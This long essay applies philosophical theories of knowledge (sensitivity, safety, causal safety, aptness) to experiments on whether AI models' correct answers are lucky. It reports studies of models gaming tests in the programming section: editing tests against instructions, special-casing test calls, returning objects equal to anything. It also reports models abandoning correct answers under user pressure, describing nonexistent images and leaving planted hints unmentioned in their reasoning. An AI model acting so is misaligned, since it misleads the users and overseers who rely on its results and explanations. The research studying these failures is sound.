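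Models are often asked questions whose answers depend on events the prompt doesn't reveal. If a user asks whether a parcel posted on Monday will arrive by Wednesday, the prompt is the same whether or not the van breaks down on Tuesday. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt therefore has no sensitivity to breakdowns, however good its reasoning. The best reply is to measure sensitivity only on variants where the input shows that the right answer has changed. Errors that no input could have revealed still lower the answer's safety.

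A deeper objection concerns closure, the principle that if a person knows P, and believes Q because P implies it, then the person knows Q. Nozick deliberately rejected this principle. People would notice if they lost their hands in an accident, so their belief that they have hands is sensitive. Their belief that they are not handless brains in vats is not sensitive, because they would still hold it if they were. Nozick concluded that people can know the first without knowing the second, and used this against sceptics who argue that nobody knows anything about the outside world.

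Saul Kripke found a case where the same result is merely embarrassing. An area contains real barns and convincing fakes, and only the real ones are red. A driver who knows none of this sees a red barn. The belief "that is a red barn" is sensitive, because no fake looks like a red barn. The belief "that is a barn" is not, because the driver would also have taken a white fake for a barn. So under Nozick's original condition, the driver can know that it is a red barn but not that it is a barn.

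This can easily happen with a model. Suppose it reads a contract and correctly reports that the parties signed it on 15 March. A tester writes 50 variants with other signing dates and 50 with no signature. The model reports the other dates correctly, but for each unsigned contract it invents a date other than 15 March. The answer "signed on 15 March" is wrong in all 100 variants and the model never gives it, so the sensitivity of that answer is 100%. But the answer implies that the parties signed the contract, and the model says they did in all 50 variants where they didn't, so the sensitivity of "signed" is zero.

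Some of Nozick's defenders reply that the driver infers "barn" from "red barn" and would not make that inference in front of a white fake, so both beliefs are sensitive when their basis is held constant. Alspector-Kelly answers that the driver is unaware that colour matters, so if people in ordinary fake-barn country don't know that they are looking at a barn, this driver doesn't either. The contract model would also pass under the defenders' repair, because in the unsigned variants it would infer "signed" from a different date. That pass does not help a user who needs to know whether there is a signature, so a tester has to check separately each thing that the user will rely on.

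Supporters of safety say that it preserves closure because the belief that one is not a brain in a vat is also safe. Alspector-Kelly objects that this belief would be just as safe if it came from an astrologer. He also describes a case where safety violates closure. A man sees on a monitor that his Lamborghini is in its parking spot and infers that nobody has stolen it. His belief about where the car is is safe, since he could not easily be wrong about that. His belief that nobody has stolen it is not safe, because he could easily have lent the car to a friend who is secretly a thief and watched the friend drive it away, still believing that nobody had stolen it. Defenders of safety can reply by defining the basis of a belief more narrowly, but philosophers dispute whether such definitions are plausible.

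### Causal safety

Vandenburgh proposes looking at what caused the evidence instead of measuring the distance between possible worlds. He illustrates this with a case from Roderick Chisholm, in which someone mistakes a rock for a sheep and believes there is a sheep in the field. There happens to be a real sheep elsewhere in the field. If the surrounding land is too harsh for sheep, the animal could not easily have been anywhere else, so the belief is safe even though it is true by luck.

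Vandenburgh describes how the appearance of a sheep comes about with an equation:

A = (S and not U′) or U

S means that there is a sheep, and A means that there appears to be one. U and U′ are error terms, which stand for ways the usual connection between S and A can fail. U means that something other than a sheep causes the appearance, such as a rock, a dog or a hallucination. U′ means that something prevents a real sheep from causing it, for example because the sheep is hidden. According to the equation, there appears to be a sheep if there is one and nothing prevents it from causing the appearance, or if something else causes the appearance.

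S, U and U′ can each be true or false, which gives eight combinations. A is true in five of them, and in two of those five there is no sheep. Whether the person knows there is a sheep depends on whether they can ignore those two. Under Vandenburgh's rule, a combination is relevant if every error term true in it is either true in the actual case or likely given the evidence. "Likely" means its probability is above some threshold. A belief is causally safe if it is true in every relevant combination that fits the evidence.

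An error term can therefore block knowledge in two ways, by being true in the actual case or by being likely.

| Case | Is U true? | Is U likely? | Causally safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sheep in plain view | No | No | Yes |
| A rock in view and a sheep hidden elsewhere | Yes | No | No |
| A sheep that looks like a grey-white blob in the distance | No | Yes | No |
| A real barn among many fakes | No | Yes, in that area | No |

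This matches most people's judgments about the earlier cases. Something other than the temperature causes the broken thermometer's reading, so U is true and the belief is not causally safe, whatever the helper does to the room. In the party case, no error term is true, and hosts rarely move a party after announcing its location, so the guest knows where it is.

Whether error is "likely" under this rule, however, depends on which cases one counts. Vandenburgh counts nearby buildings in the barn case, which makes error likely. But when an enemy almost always tampers with one particular clock and happens to leave it alone today, Vandenburgh counts nearby clocks in general, which makes error unlikely. The old problem of deciding which worlds are close therefore returns as a problem of deciding which cases to count. Vandenburgh also admits difficulty with a helper who measures the temperature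 some other way and sets the thermometer to match. If the helper belongs to the normal causal structure, the belief may be causally safe by chance.

The threshold also works poorly for long chains of reasoning. It applies to each error separately, so many small risks can add up without any one of them crossing it. If a model's solution has 50 steps and each has an independent 2% chance of error, all the steps will be right only about 36% of the time.

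In the earlier X-ray example, S is the infection, A is the output "Covid", and U is anything else that produces this output, such as the space above the patient's shoulders. U is true in every false alarm, so the share of false alarms among the model's Covid diagnoses is a minimum estimate of how likely U is. The true figure also includes correct diagnoses that U produced. Counting right and wrong answers cannot identify these, so a tester has to change what happens inside the model or alter the suspect feature in the image.

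### Success that comes from competence

Sosa eventually gave up the idea that knowledge requires safety. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he compared belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. For Sosa, knowledge is apt belief. The person with the thermometer lacks knowledge because the belief is true thanks to the helper, not the person's competence.

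Aptness and safety give different results in the fake-barn case. The driver's good eyesight explains why the belief is true, so the belief may well be apt, although it could easily have been false and is therefore unsafe. Pritchard holds that people have two separate intuitions about knowledge, that it excludes luck and that it comes from ability, and his theory combines safety with aptness. The barn case does not clearly support him. Grundmann cites a 2016 study by Horvath and Wiegmann suggesting that most expert epistemologists do not share the textbook view that the driver lacks knowledge.

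Applying aptness to models requires saying what competence is. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use cognitive scientists' distinction between competence and performance. Good performance is evidence of competence but not proof of it, and a competent system can still perform poorly when something unrelated to the ability interferes.

Competence could mean a disposition to answer a certain kind of question correctly under normal conditions, in which case global safety measures it. A more demanding definition also requires a suitable procedure inside the model. Millière and Buckner distinguish learning particular associations, such as that "cat" follows "curiosity killed the", from following a procedure that works the same way whatever the subject. They describe a model that was trained on short symbolic programs. It relied on shallow rules of thumb at first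 and later developed a general mechanism for tracing the value of a variable.

Aptness requires that the mechanism produced the answer, not only that the model has the mechanism. Millière and Buckner report evidence that language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms (simple arguments with two premises), and that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it. If a conclusion is both valid and believable, a model with that circuit might accept it for either reason, but the answer is apt only if the model accepted it because it is valid. Aptness therefore describes the desired connection better than safety does, but it is harder to test.

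### Does a wrong reason matter if the answers are right?

Reliabilists think much of this effort is unnecessary. Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process likely to produce true beliefs. Vandenburgh describes how Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this idea to computer models, and also describes Mishra's (2021) view that signs that a model uses the wrong features are a problem only if those features lead to errors in practice.

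This position is stronger than trusting a high test score, because what matters is the model's error rate in actual use, which is often higher than on a curated test. Durán and Formanek therefore look for a history of successful use, evidence of robustness and support from experts in the field. Reliabilists can also point out that methods for finding a model's reasons are uncertain, while errors are easy to count once the correct answers are known. Most patients would reasonably prefer a detector that relies on strange reasons and errs in one case in a hundred to a doctor who relies on good reasons and errs in five.

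Vandenburgh himself gives an example that supports them. A model receives two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and must determine whether x is 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and outputs "1" if z is above 0.5. Since z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, the answer is right in all four cases. Yet y is irrelevant to the question, and a method that detects influences on z would correctly flag it. Finding that a model uses an irrelevant feature therefore does not prove that its answers are fragile. But the example depends on which inputs are possible. If y could also be −2, z would be 0.4 when x is 1, and the model would be wrong.

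Vandenburgh answers the reliabilists with the Blue Bus case, which philosophers of law have discussed since the 1980s. A bus causes a crash, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Blaming the company would be right four times out of five in such cases, but nobody can know that one of its buses caused this crash, because the figure contains no information about the crash itself. An eyewitness who is right 80% of the time seems to provide better evidence, because what happened at the scene caused the testimony.

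Ordinary safety cannot always explain this. If no other company had buses near the crash, the belief that the Blue Bus Company was responsible could not easily have been false, but the evidence would be no better. Causal safety explains it because no causal path leads from the crash to the evidence. There is therefore no error term to dismiss as unlikely, and the possibility that another company was responsible remains relevant.

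Vandenburgh suggests that some models resemble the bus statistics because their accuracy comes from how common each answer is, or from features that merely correlate with the answer. He argues that such a model cannot give its users knowledge, and that without knowledge they should neither stop investigating nor act on the answer.

The analogy is only partly convincing. People often act on probabilities without knowledge, as insurers do. The comparison with the eyewitness also poses a problem for causal safety, because an error that occurs one time in five does not seem negligible. A reliabilist can deal with the model that calls every patient healthy by measuring its error rate separately for sick patients.

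The case is stronger where conditions may change. Vandenburgh mentions models that recognise birds partly by their background, so that water suggests a gull and land a warbler. Such a model may do very well in the wild and fail in a zoo. A reliabilist who measures errors only in the wild will discover this failure after the model is used in a zoo, whereas someone who knows that the model relies on the background can predict it. Reliabilists can accept this argument, since it treats the wrong reason as evidence about future errors.

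They cannot accept that a correct answer in stable conditions is defective merely because of its cause. Ordinary safety, on Vandenburgh's own reading, largely supports their view. If nearby cases are those likely to occur where people use the model, and gulls on water vastly outnumber warblers on water, then the answer "gull" is as safe as it is accurate. The answer fails only the rule that an error term must not be true in the actual case.

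### Whose knowledge is at stake

In Russell's clock example, the question is whether the person who looks at the clock knows the time, since the clock has no beliefs. Vandenburgh treats models the same way. A model's output is evidence, somewhat like a thermometer reading and somewhat like testimony, and the user may or may not be able to know from it that the output is correct. On this view, the tests in the previous section apply even if a model has no beliefs, as long as it gives answers that someone might rely on.

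Whether the model itself knows anything is a separate question, which on most accounts depends on whether models have beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe a wide range of opinion on whether they do. Cappelen and Dever argue that people who reliably recognise a model as answering questions are entitled to attribute to it the beliefs that answering presupposes. Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence that models have internal representations but doubt that these amount to beliefs, partly because the models' outputs vary so much with the prompt. Levinstein and Herrmann tested methods for detecting from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true. Methods fitted to one set of statements did worse than chance on the same statements with a "not" added.

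In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They also asked about 100 people, roughly half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, to rate a plain-language statement of each definition.

| Definition | What it requires of a model, for a statement p | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
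| True belief | p is true, and the model believes p and all that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | p is true, and the model believes it and has a justification that others can at least partly interpret | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as a basic notion | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
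| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive success | Believing p leads to correct predictions about relevant matters | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The definition based on intellectual virtue, a relative of Sosa's aptness, was the only one that more than half of each group accepted, but it is also among the hardest to test. Only 11% of the philosophers said that language models know things now, and 54% said they don't, compared with 34% and 31% of the computer scientists. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. Both groups were small, and the survey predates today's models. None of the five definitions is safety or sensitivity, although the list credits justified true belief to Nozick, who is known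 for the sensitivity theory.

An example from Fierro and colleagues shows how much the choice of definition matters. The small model Llama-3-8B answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. Because these answers contradict each other, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals by the first definition, but it does by the second, since it could give a correct step-by-step explanation of why they are. However, a correct explanation written on request does not show what produced the original answer, so the second definition, applied in this way, would count some accidentally correct answers as knowledge.

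Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends a weaker notion of knowledge that does not depend on belief. She takes it from Martin Davies, who in 1990 set three conditions for tacit knowledge, meaning rules that guide a system's behaviour although nobody can simply read them off. First, the system's inputs and outputs must have meaning. Second, inputs with related meanings must share some property that the system can respond to. Third, answers that belong together must have a common internal cause, so that, for example, one component is at work in all the answers about where the Eiffel Tower is. A system that had memorised each answer separately would fail the third condition. Davies thought neural networks could not meet the second. Budding relaxes it, requiring only that a model represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers.

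Budding's main evidence is a study by Meng and colleagues (2022) of an early language model, GPT-J. They altered a small part of the model so that it placed a landmark in a different city. The model then usually gave the new location when questions were reworded, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. This is what we would expect if the answers had a common cause. Budding acknowledges that the edits did not always carry over, and that a later study found that editing other places in the model worked about as well, so the method may not have found where the fact is stored. She also notes that many philosophers would not call such states beliefs, because a system can have them without the concepts needed to express them and can use them only for limited purposes.

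Tacit knowledge in this sense can be false. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome meets Davies's conditions as well as it did before the edit. A common cause also does not have to be a good one, since a single component that responds to the space above patients' shoulders could produce all of an X-ray model's Covid diagnoses. Budding's account can help to distinguish a general rule from a collection of memorised answers, but not to determine whether the rule has anything to do with what makes the answers right.

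## Experiments that change the question

The most direct way to find out whether a correct answer was an accident is to change the question and ask again. This tests different things depending on how the change affects the right answer. Rewording a question or adding an irrelevant sentence tests adherence, because the right answer stays the same. Adding a fifth leg to a picture of a dog and asking how many legs the animal has tests sensitivity, because the right answer changes from four to five. Changing the numbers in a sum also changes the right answer, but researchers usually record only whether the new answer is correct, which mostly measures global safety.

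### Shortcuts in X-rays, sentences and sums

The Covid detectors that used the space above patients' shoulders are an early example. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained them on 408 X-rays of Covid patients from scientific papers and websites, and about 112,000 X-rays of other patients from one American hospital. The models did well on new images from the same two sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

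The team then edited individual images. X-rays carry a small marker labeling the left or right side, and its style differed between the two sources. When they swapped the markers between a Covid image and a Covid-free one, the predicted odds of Covid rose for the image that received the marker from the Covid image and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the shoulders up to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds.

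Vandenburgh reports that the team also paired healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients, and that the models did worse on these images. Each of these images can test the adherence of "healthy", because the right answer is the same as for the healthy patient's original. It can also test the sensitivity of "Covid", because the right answer has changed from the Covid patient's original.

Testing a model at another hospital does not reliably expose a shortcut, because the shortcut may work there too. DeGrave's team found the same difference in patients' positioning in the Spanish images, so some of the performance on those images may have had nothing to do with lungs. A follow-up, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, examined the data instead of the diagnostic models. It used "shortcut detectives", models that each test whether one feature is enough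 to tell the Covid images from the rest. Sharpness alone or contrast alone was enough in COVIDx, a public dataset, but neither was enough in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) found similar behaviour in language models of the time. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they relied heavily on shared words. "The actor danced" appears word for word inside "The doctor near the actor danced", but does not follow from it. Vandenburgh cites Geirhos and colleagues (2020) for the general method of detecting shortcuts, which is to change the feature that matters and keep the background. For example, if the model correctly identified a gull on the water, the tester replaces the gull with a warbler.

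In mathematics, researchers began by adding irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) summarises two of these studies. Shi and colleagues (2023) found that one irrelevant sentence sharply reduced accuracy, and *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reported that a single irrelevant clause reduced it by up to 65%.

### Rewording and irrelevant additions

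In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked seven language models for the birth dates of 128 people, wording each question in 32 ways. They minimized random sampling, so differences between the answers came from the wording. GPT-4, tested in July 2023, gave the right date 54.4% of the time. When it gave the same date for all 32 wordings, that date was right 90.8% of the time.

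Agreement between wordings is therefore a useful sign for someone who does not know the answer. But part of the improvement probably comes from the models being more consistent about famous people, whose birth dates also appear more often in training text. Consistency correlated strongly with the number of views of a person's Wikipedia page (0.72). A model can also be consistent but mostly wrong. Falcon-7B, a small model, gave one date under all 32 wordings for 20 of the people, and was right about only one of them.

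A model can also pass a rewording test and then abandon its answer when a user objects. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, put 1,500 factual questions to eight small open models. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, and then insisted for up to four turns that a particular wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer in 52% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

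Failures like these do not show that the first answer was lucky. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, gave up its first answer under pressure on 300 of its 313 questions. When the researchers asked again in a new conversation, it answered 267 of the 300 correctly. The new conversation also used a different prompt, so they ran another comparison on 46 cases, keeping the final question the same. The model was right in 16 cases when it could see the whole argument and in 42 when it could see only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. It had evidently retained the fact despite the pressure. Such an argument belongs in the neighbourhood when someone uses the model to think a problem through, but not when someone asks one question and leaves.

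Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, try to predict which answers will move. They train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to sort statements into those the model treats as true, as false or as neither. For a statement P that the model treats as true, they then take every other statement x that it does not treat as false, and estimate how strongly the model supports P given x. The stability of P is

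γ(P) = the share of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t,

where t is the lowest level of support found among the statements that the model treats as true. Suppose a model supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but has not ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then the less stable of the two.

The team tested 12 models on three subjects. In 30 of the 36 model-subject combinations, less stable statements moved more under repeated challenge than more stable statements with similar support. Statements about the locations of cities had a typical stability of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for statements about what medicines treat. But the measure applies to whatever a model treats as true, so a misconception that fits well with the model's other beliefs could score as highly as a fact.

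Akimitsu's own experiment uses 60 graduate microeconomics problems, which are much harder than school arithmetic and each have one verified answer. A second version of each problem adds a distracting passage, typically 37 words long, that looks relevant but changes neither the answer nor the method. Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times each, with and without a request to explain.

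With the request, accuracy fell from 62.2% on the clean problems to 49.1% on those with the passage. Without the request, it fell from 55.2% to 43.6%. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, and the exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by only 0.2 percentage points. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be chance.

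The passage affected the reasoning as well as the answers. Among responses to the request for an explanation, the share whose reasoning matched the reference solution fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. The share whose final answer followed from the reasoning fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%, so checking that alone would have missed nearly all of the damage.

Losses were also largest, at 17.6 points, on the problems a model had rated easiest, and smallest, at 6.1 points, on those it had rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because accuracy cannot fall on problems that a model always gets wrong. Even without the passage, the models had never solved 42% of the hardest-rated problems, compared with 14% of the easiest-rated ones.

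Akimitsu concludes that the passage separates recalling a familiar pattern from working out an answer. The drop shows that many correct answers depended on the absence of a distraction, but not that the models had merely recalled them. A student who can derive the answer may also follow a misleading hint, and the experiment included no human contestants, so it did not measure how often that happens.

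### Familiar objects with one thing changed

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested sensitivity by altering familiar pictures and asking five leading models of early 2025 to count. They added a third leg to chickens and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and made similar changes to flags and chessboards. Every model scored 100% on the unmodified pictures. On the altered ones, they averaged 17%, and about 76% of the answers matched the familiar version. The models counted the legs of altered animals correctly only 2% of the time.

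The 17% is an average over seven kinds of picture. One kind, optical illusions with yes-or-no questions, inflates it, because guessing gets half the answers right and about half of the pictures were unaltered. The other six average about 11%.

Poor image perception explains only part of this. The background makes an object easier to recognise as a familiar one, and when the researchers removed it, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. A probe also recovered the number of legs with 95% accuracy from the image-processing components of such models, so the information was there, but the answers mostly did not depend on it. Asking the models to check their work barely helped. People also made mistakes under time pressure, with scores ranging from about 45% to 96%. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025, did about as badly as the earlier models.

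A model that says "three stripes" because it has recognised an Adidas logo is right about almost every Adidas logo it sees. Four-striped versions are rare, and five-legged dogs are even rarer. On Vandenburgh's view of which situations are nearby, the model's answers about familiar objects are therefore safe in ordinary use, although they are not sensitive. That is good enough for captioning holiday photographs, but useless to a customs officer looking for counterfeit shoes, who needs the model to notice a fourth stripe.

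Vo's team also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", which fit the safety and sensitivity scheme because the right answer is "yes" for every original picture and "no" for every altered one. The models were right on all the originals and 25% of the altered pictures, so "yes" has an adherence of 100% and a sensitivity of 25%. Its safety depends on the proportion of altered pictures. With 100 pictures of each kind, a model would say "yes" about 175 times and be right 100 of those times, for a safety of 57%. If only one picture in a thousand were altered, safety would be 99.9%.

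The economics exam can measure only adherence, because both versions of a problem have the same right answer. Adherence here is the share of a model's correct answers that stay correct when the passage is added. Akimitsu's averages give only an upper limit on that share, because a model may sometimes solve only the version with the passage. Adherence is at most 49.1 divided by 62.2, or 79%, and it reaches that figure only if every problem a model solved with the passage was one it also solved without it.

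| | Safety | Sensitivity | Adherence | Global safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akimitsu: misleading passage added | 100% by design | Undefined | At most 79% | Same as adherence |
| Vo and colleagues: equal numbers of original and altered pictures | 57% | 25% | 100% | 63% |
| Vo and colleagues: one altered picture in 1,000 | 99.9% | 25% | 100% | 99.9% |

The 100% in the first row says nothing about the models, just as it did when the only question was 17 × 24.

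### Swapping or removing the picture

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a medical version of the same test in *The Illusion of Readiness*. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which the right answer depends on the image, and replaced each image with one that made a different option right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%.

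Gu and colleagues see these drops as a sign that the models had learned to link particular images with particular answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read. The figures are less damning than those for altered logos. GPT-5 followed the new image about half the time, so its sensitivity was at least 52%, and probably higher, since some of its errors may have been a third option rather than the old answer.

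Removing the image altogether leaves the question without enough information to determine an answer, so the best response is to point that out. Gu's team tried this on 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, while random guessing would give 20%. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually declined to answer. Ranking the models by correct answers would put GPT-4o last, even though its response was the most sensible.

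To find out where the extra correct answers came from, the team replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. This made the task easier with the image, and GPT-5's accuracy rose to 90.9% when all four wrong options were unrelated. Without the image, its accuracy fell to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. The model's earlier success without the image therefore seems to have depended on the original set of options. It may have memorized them in training or picked the option that the others resembled.

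*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. These figures include lucky guesses, but guessing alone is far from enough to explain them. A model that scores 80% on four-option questions with the images would keep 31% of that accuracy by choosing at random.

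The team also trained a small text-only model on the questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen before, it beat all the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It did this without seeing any X-rays, by learning how ReXVQA's questions and answers fit together.

The models rarely mentioned that an image was missing. In a separate test covering 20 subjects, they confidently described details of nonexistent images more than 60% of the time on average, and these descriptions looked just like the ones they gave for real images. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they did not mention that the image was missing. A tester who asks a model to guess in order to find questions that can be answered without an image will therefore miss some.

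These results cast doubt on the benchmarks, but they don't show how the models use an image when they have one. A correct answer without the image shows that the text was enough to produce it. A radiologist could often guess correctly from a patient's history too, but would still look at the scan. Swapping the image gives better evidence of how a model uses it, because the text stays the same while the right answer changes.

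### New numbers and new methods

Changing the numbers in a problem reveals whether a model has memorised the answer, but not whether it has memorised a method that it applies wherever the wording looks familiar. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested for both in *MATH-Perturb*. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American school competition problems, and had twelve doctoral students write two variants of each. The simple variant has a new answer but can still be solved by the old method. The hard variant changes the text just as little, but the old method no longer works.

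| Accuracy | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The best of these models, which already belong to an earlier generation, scored about as well on the simple variants as on the originals. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues changed the numbers in MATH problems and found that models lost 58% to 80% of their accuracy. Huang and colleagues found no comparable drop in most of their 18 models and regard the difference as progress.

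MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in maths, shows what memorised answers look like. On problems from the MATH training set, its accuracy fell from 32% on the originals to 7% on the simple variants. On problems from the test set, its accuracy was 5% on the originals and 8% on the simple variants. If the simple variants had just been harder, accuracy should have fallen on both sets.

The hard variants produced a different kind of error. One original problem seats ten people around a table, picks three at random, and asks for the probability that the three were sitting together. There are 120 ways to pick three people, and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. The hard variant has the three give presentations in a set order and asks for the probability that the first sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then be in the middle, which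 is true in a third of the consecutive cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It was right in 10 of 20 attempts, and three of its ten errors were of this type.

Giving the old answer to the new problem is a failure of sensitivity in the strict sense, but most of the drop on the hard variants has other causes. Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors by each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or answers. The rest included calculation slips and missed cases, which become more common as problems get harder. Huang and colleagues say the hard variants require deeper mathematics, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also describes them as more complex to solve. Every variant has a different answer from the original problem, so a model's accuracy sets a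 lower limit on its sensitivity. Even on the hard variants, o1-mini's sensitivity was at least 78.5%.

Its results also show how much a pass depends on which variants testers thought to try. A tester who used only the simple variants would have found no weakness in o1-mini, but the model answered more than one in five of the hard variants of the same 279 problems incorrectly.

### Programs that should fail their tests

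Programmers usually check a solution by running automatic tests on it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the tests contradict the task, so that a correct program has to fail. In one version they changed a single expected value, so a test might require the result 3 where the task description implies 2. In the other they added a test that conflicts with an existing one. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed.

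On tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, GPT-5 still passed 76% of those with one changed value and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On shorter programming puzzles with one changed value, it passed only 2.9%. If "this program passes" counts as the model's answer, no such answer here indicates a correct program. The model's sensitivity is the share of tasks it did not pass, which is 24%, 46% and 97% respectively.

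Some models edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the result needed to pass, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the result on the second call. One trick was to return an object programmed to count as equal to anything.

Replacing a loose prompt with the strictest one cut GPT-5's pass rate on puzzles with conflicting tests from 92% to 1%. The loosest prompt asked the model to pass all the tests, so a user might fairly say it was following instructions. But the rate was still above 85% when the prompt asked only for a program that followed the description. Letting GPT-5 flag a task for a human cut its pass rate on the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests from 54% to 9%.

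These rates make a pass weak evidence of an honest solution when the model can see and edit the tests. They do not measure how many passes on ordinary tasks come from shortcuts, because an ordinary task has an honest solution and the model may well find it. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

### Harder questions and leaked ones

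A change that looks neutral can make a question harder. In *From Small to Large* (September 2026), Nananukul and Kejriwal gave fourteen models medical exam questions, first with the answer options and then without. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The models may have got some of their original correct answers by recognising the right option without knowing much about the case. But people also find it harder to produce an answer than to choose one, and some exam questions have a single right answer only because the options leave out other reasonable ones.

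The best way to check whether difficulty explains a finding is to use a comparison in which difficulty would predict a different result. The two parts of MATH provided such a comparison for MetaMath-13B. Gu's unrelated options provided another, since they helped GPT-5 when it had the image and hurt it when it did not.

Exposure to a benchmark during training can cause the opposite problem by making a fragile answer look robust. Asadi's team found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised the models' accuracy significantly, which suggests that they had learned patterns specific to it. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for exposure by showing the models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models could do this for about one question in four. Their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorised questions probably do not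 account for most of their scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal stress that the test is indirect. A model may infer a question from distinctive options, and a failure to reconstruct one does not prove that the model never saw it.

Akimitsu keeps the 60 economics problems private and points out that anything a model remembers about a problem would affect both versions, but it might not affect them equally. A model that remembered the answer could ignore the misleading passage, so its adherence would look better than that of a model that had to work the problem out.

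Publishing the variants creates the same difficulty for every later test. Vo and colleagues have released their pictures, so a future model that correctly counts five legs on the altered puma may have learned to count legs, or it may have learned that the puma in this picture has five. A tester can find out which by showing the model a puma with a leg removed instead of added.

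## Experiments on whether the written reasoning names the real cause

A tester can vary a question to discover that a correct answer depended on something irrelevant, but has to guess what to vary. Reading the model's chain of thought would be much quicker if the real cause of the answer reliably appeared there. Researchers test whether it does by planting a cause in the prompt and then looking for it in the reasoning.

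### Planting a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the usual test in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those cases have a chain of thought that acknowledges the hint.

The share in the last step is the disclosure rate. Researchers often call it the faithfulness rate, although it covers only the one cause they planted.

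Suppose a tester asks a model which of Mars, Jupiter, Saturn and Mercury has the shortest day, and it answers Saturn. The tester asks again, adding a line of made-up metadata that gives the answer as Jupiter. The model now answers Jupiter, which is right, and explains that the largest planet spins fastest. The explanation is plausible, but the answer came from the metadata. If the metadata had given Mars, the model would probably have answered Mars.

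This is very close to a Gettier case for someone who reads the explanation and believes the answer. They have reasonable grounds for their belief, but it is true only because the tester happened to plant the right option. The match is less exact for the model, because its explanation may have had no part in producing its answer, whereas Gettier's Smith did reach his conclusion from his evidence. The model's answer is also lucky only if the hint is unreliable, since copying metadata that was always right would be a dependable way to answer.

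The disclosure rate does not measure this luck. A model that wrote "the metadata says Jupiter, so I will answer Jupiter" would pass the test, but its answer would depend on the metadata just as much as it would without the disclosure. Disclosure does warn the reader, who can then discount the answer. The evidence that the answer depends on the hint is the change in the answer in step 3.

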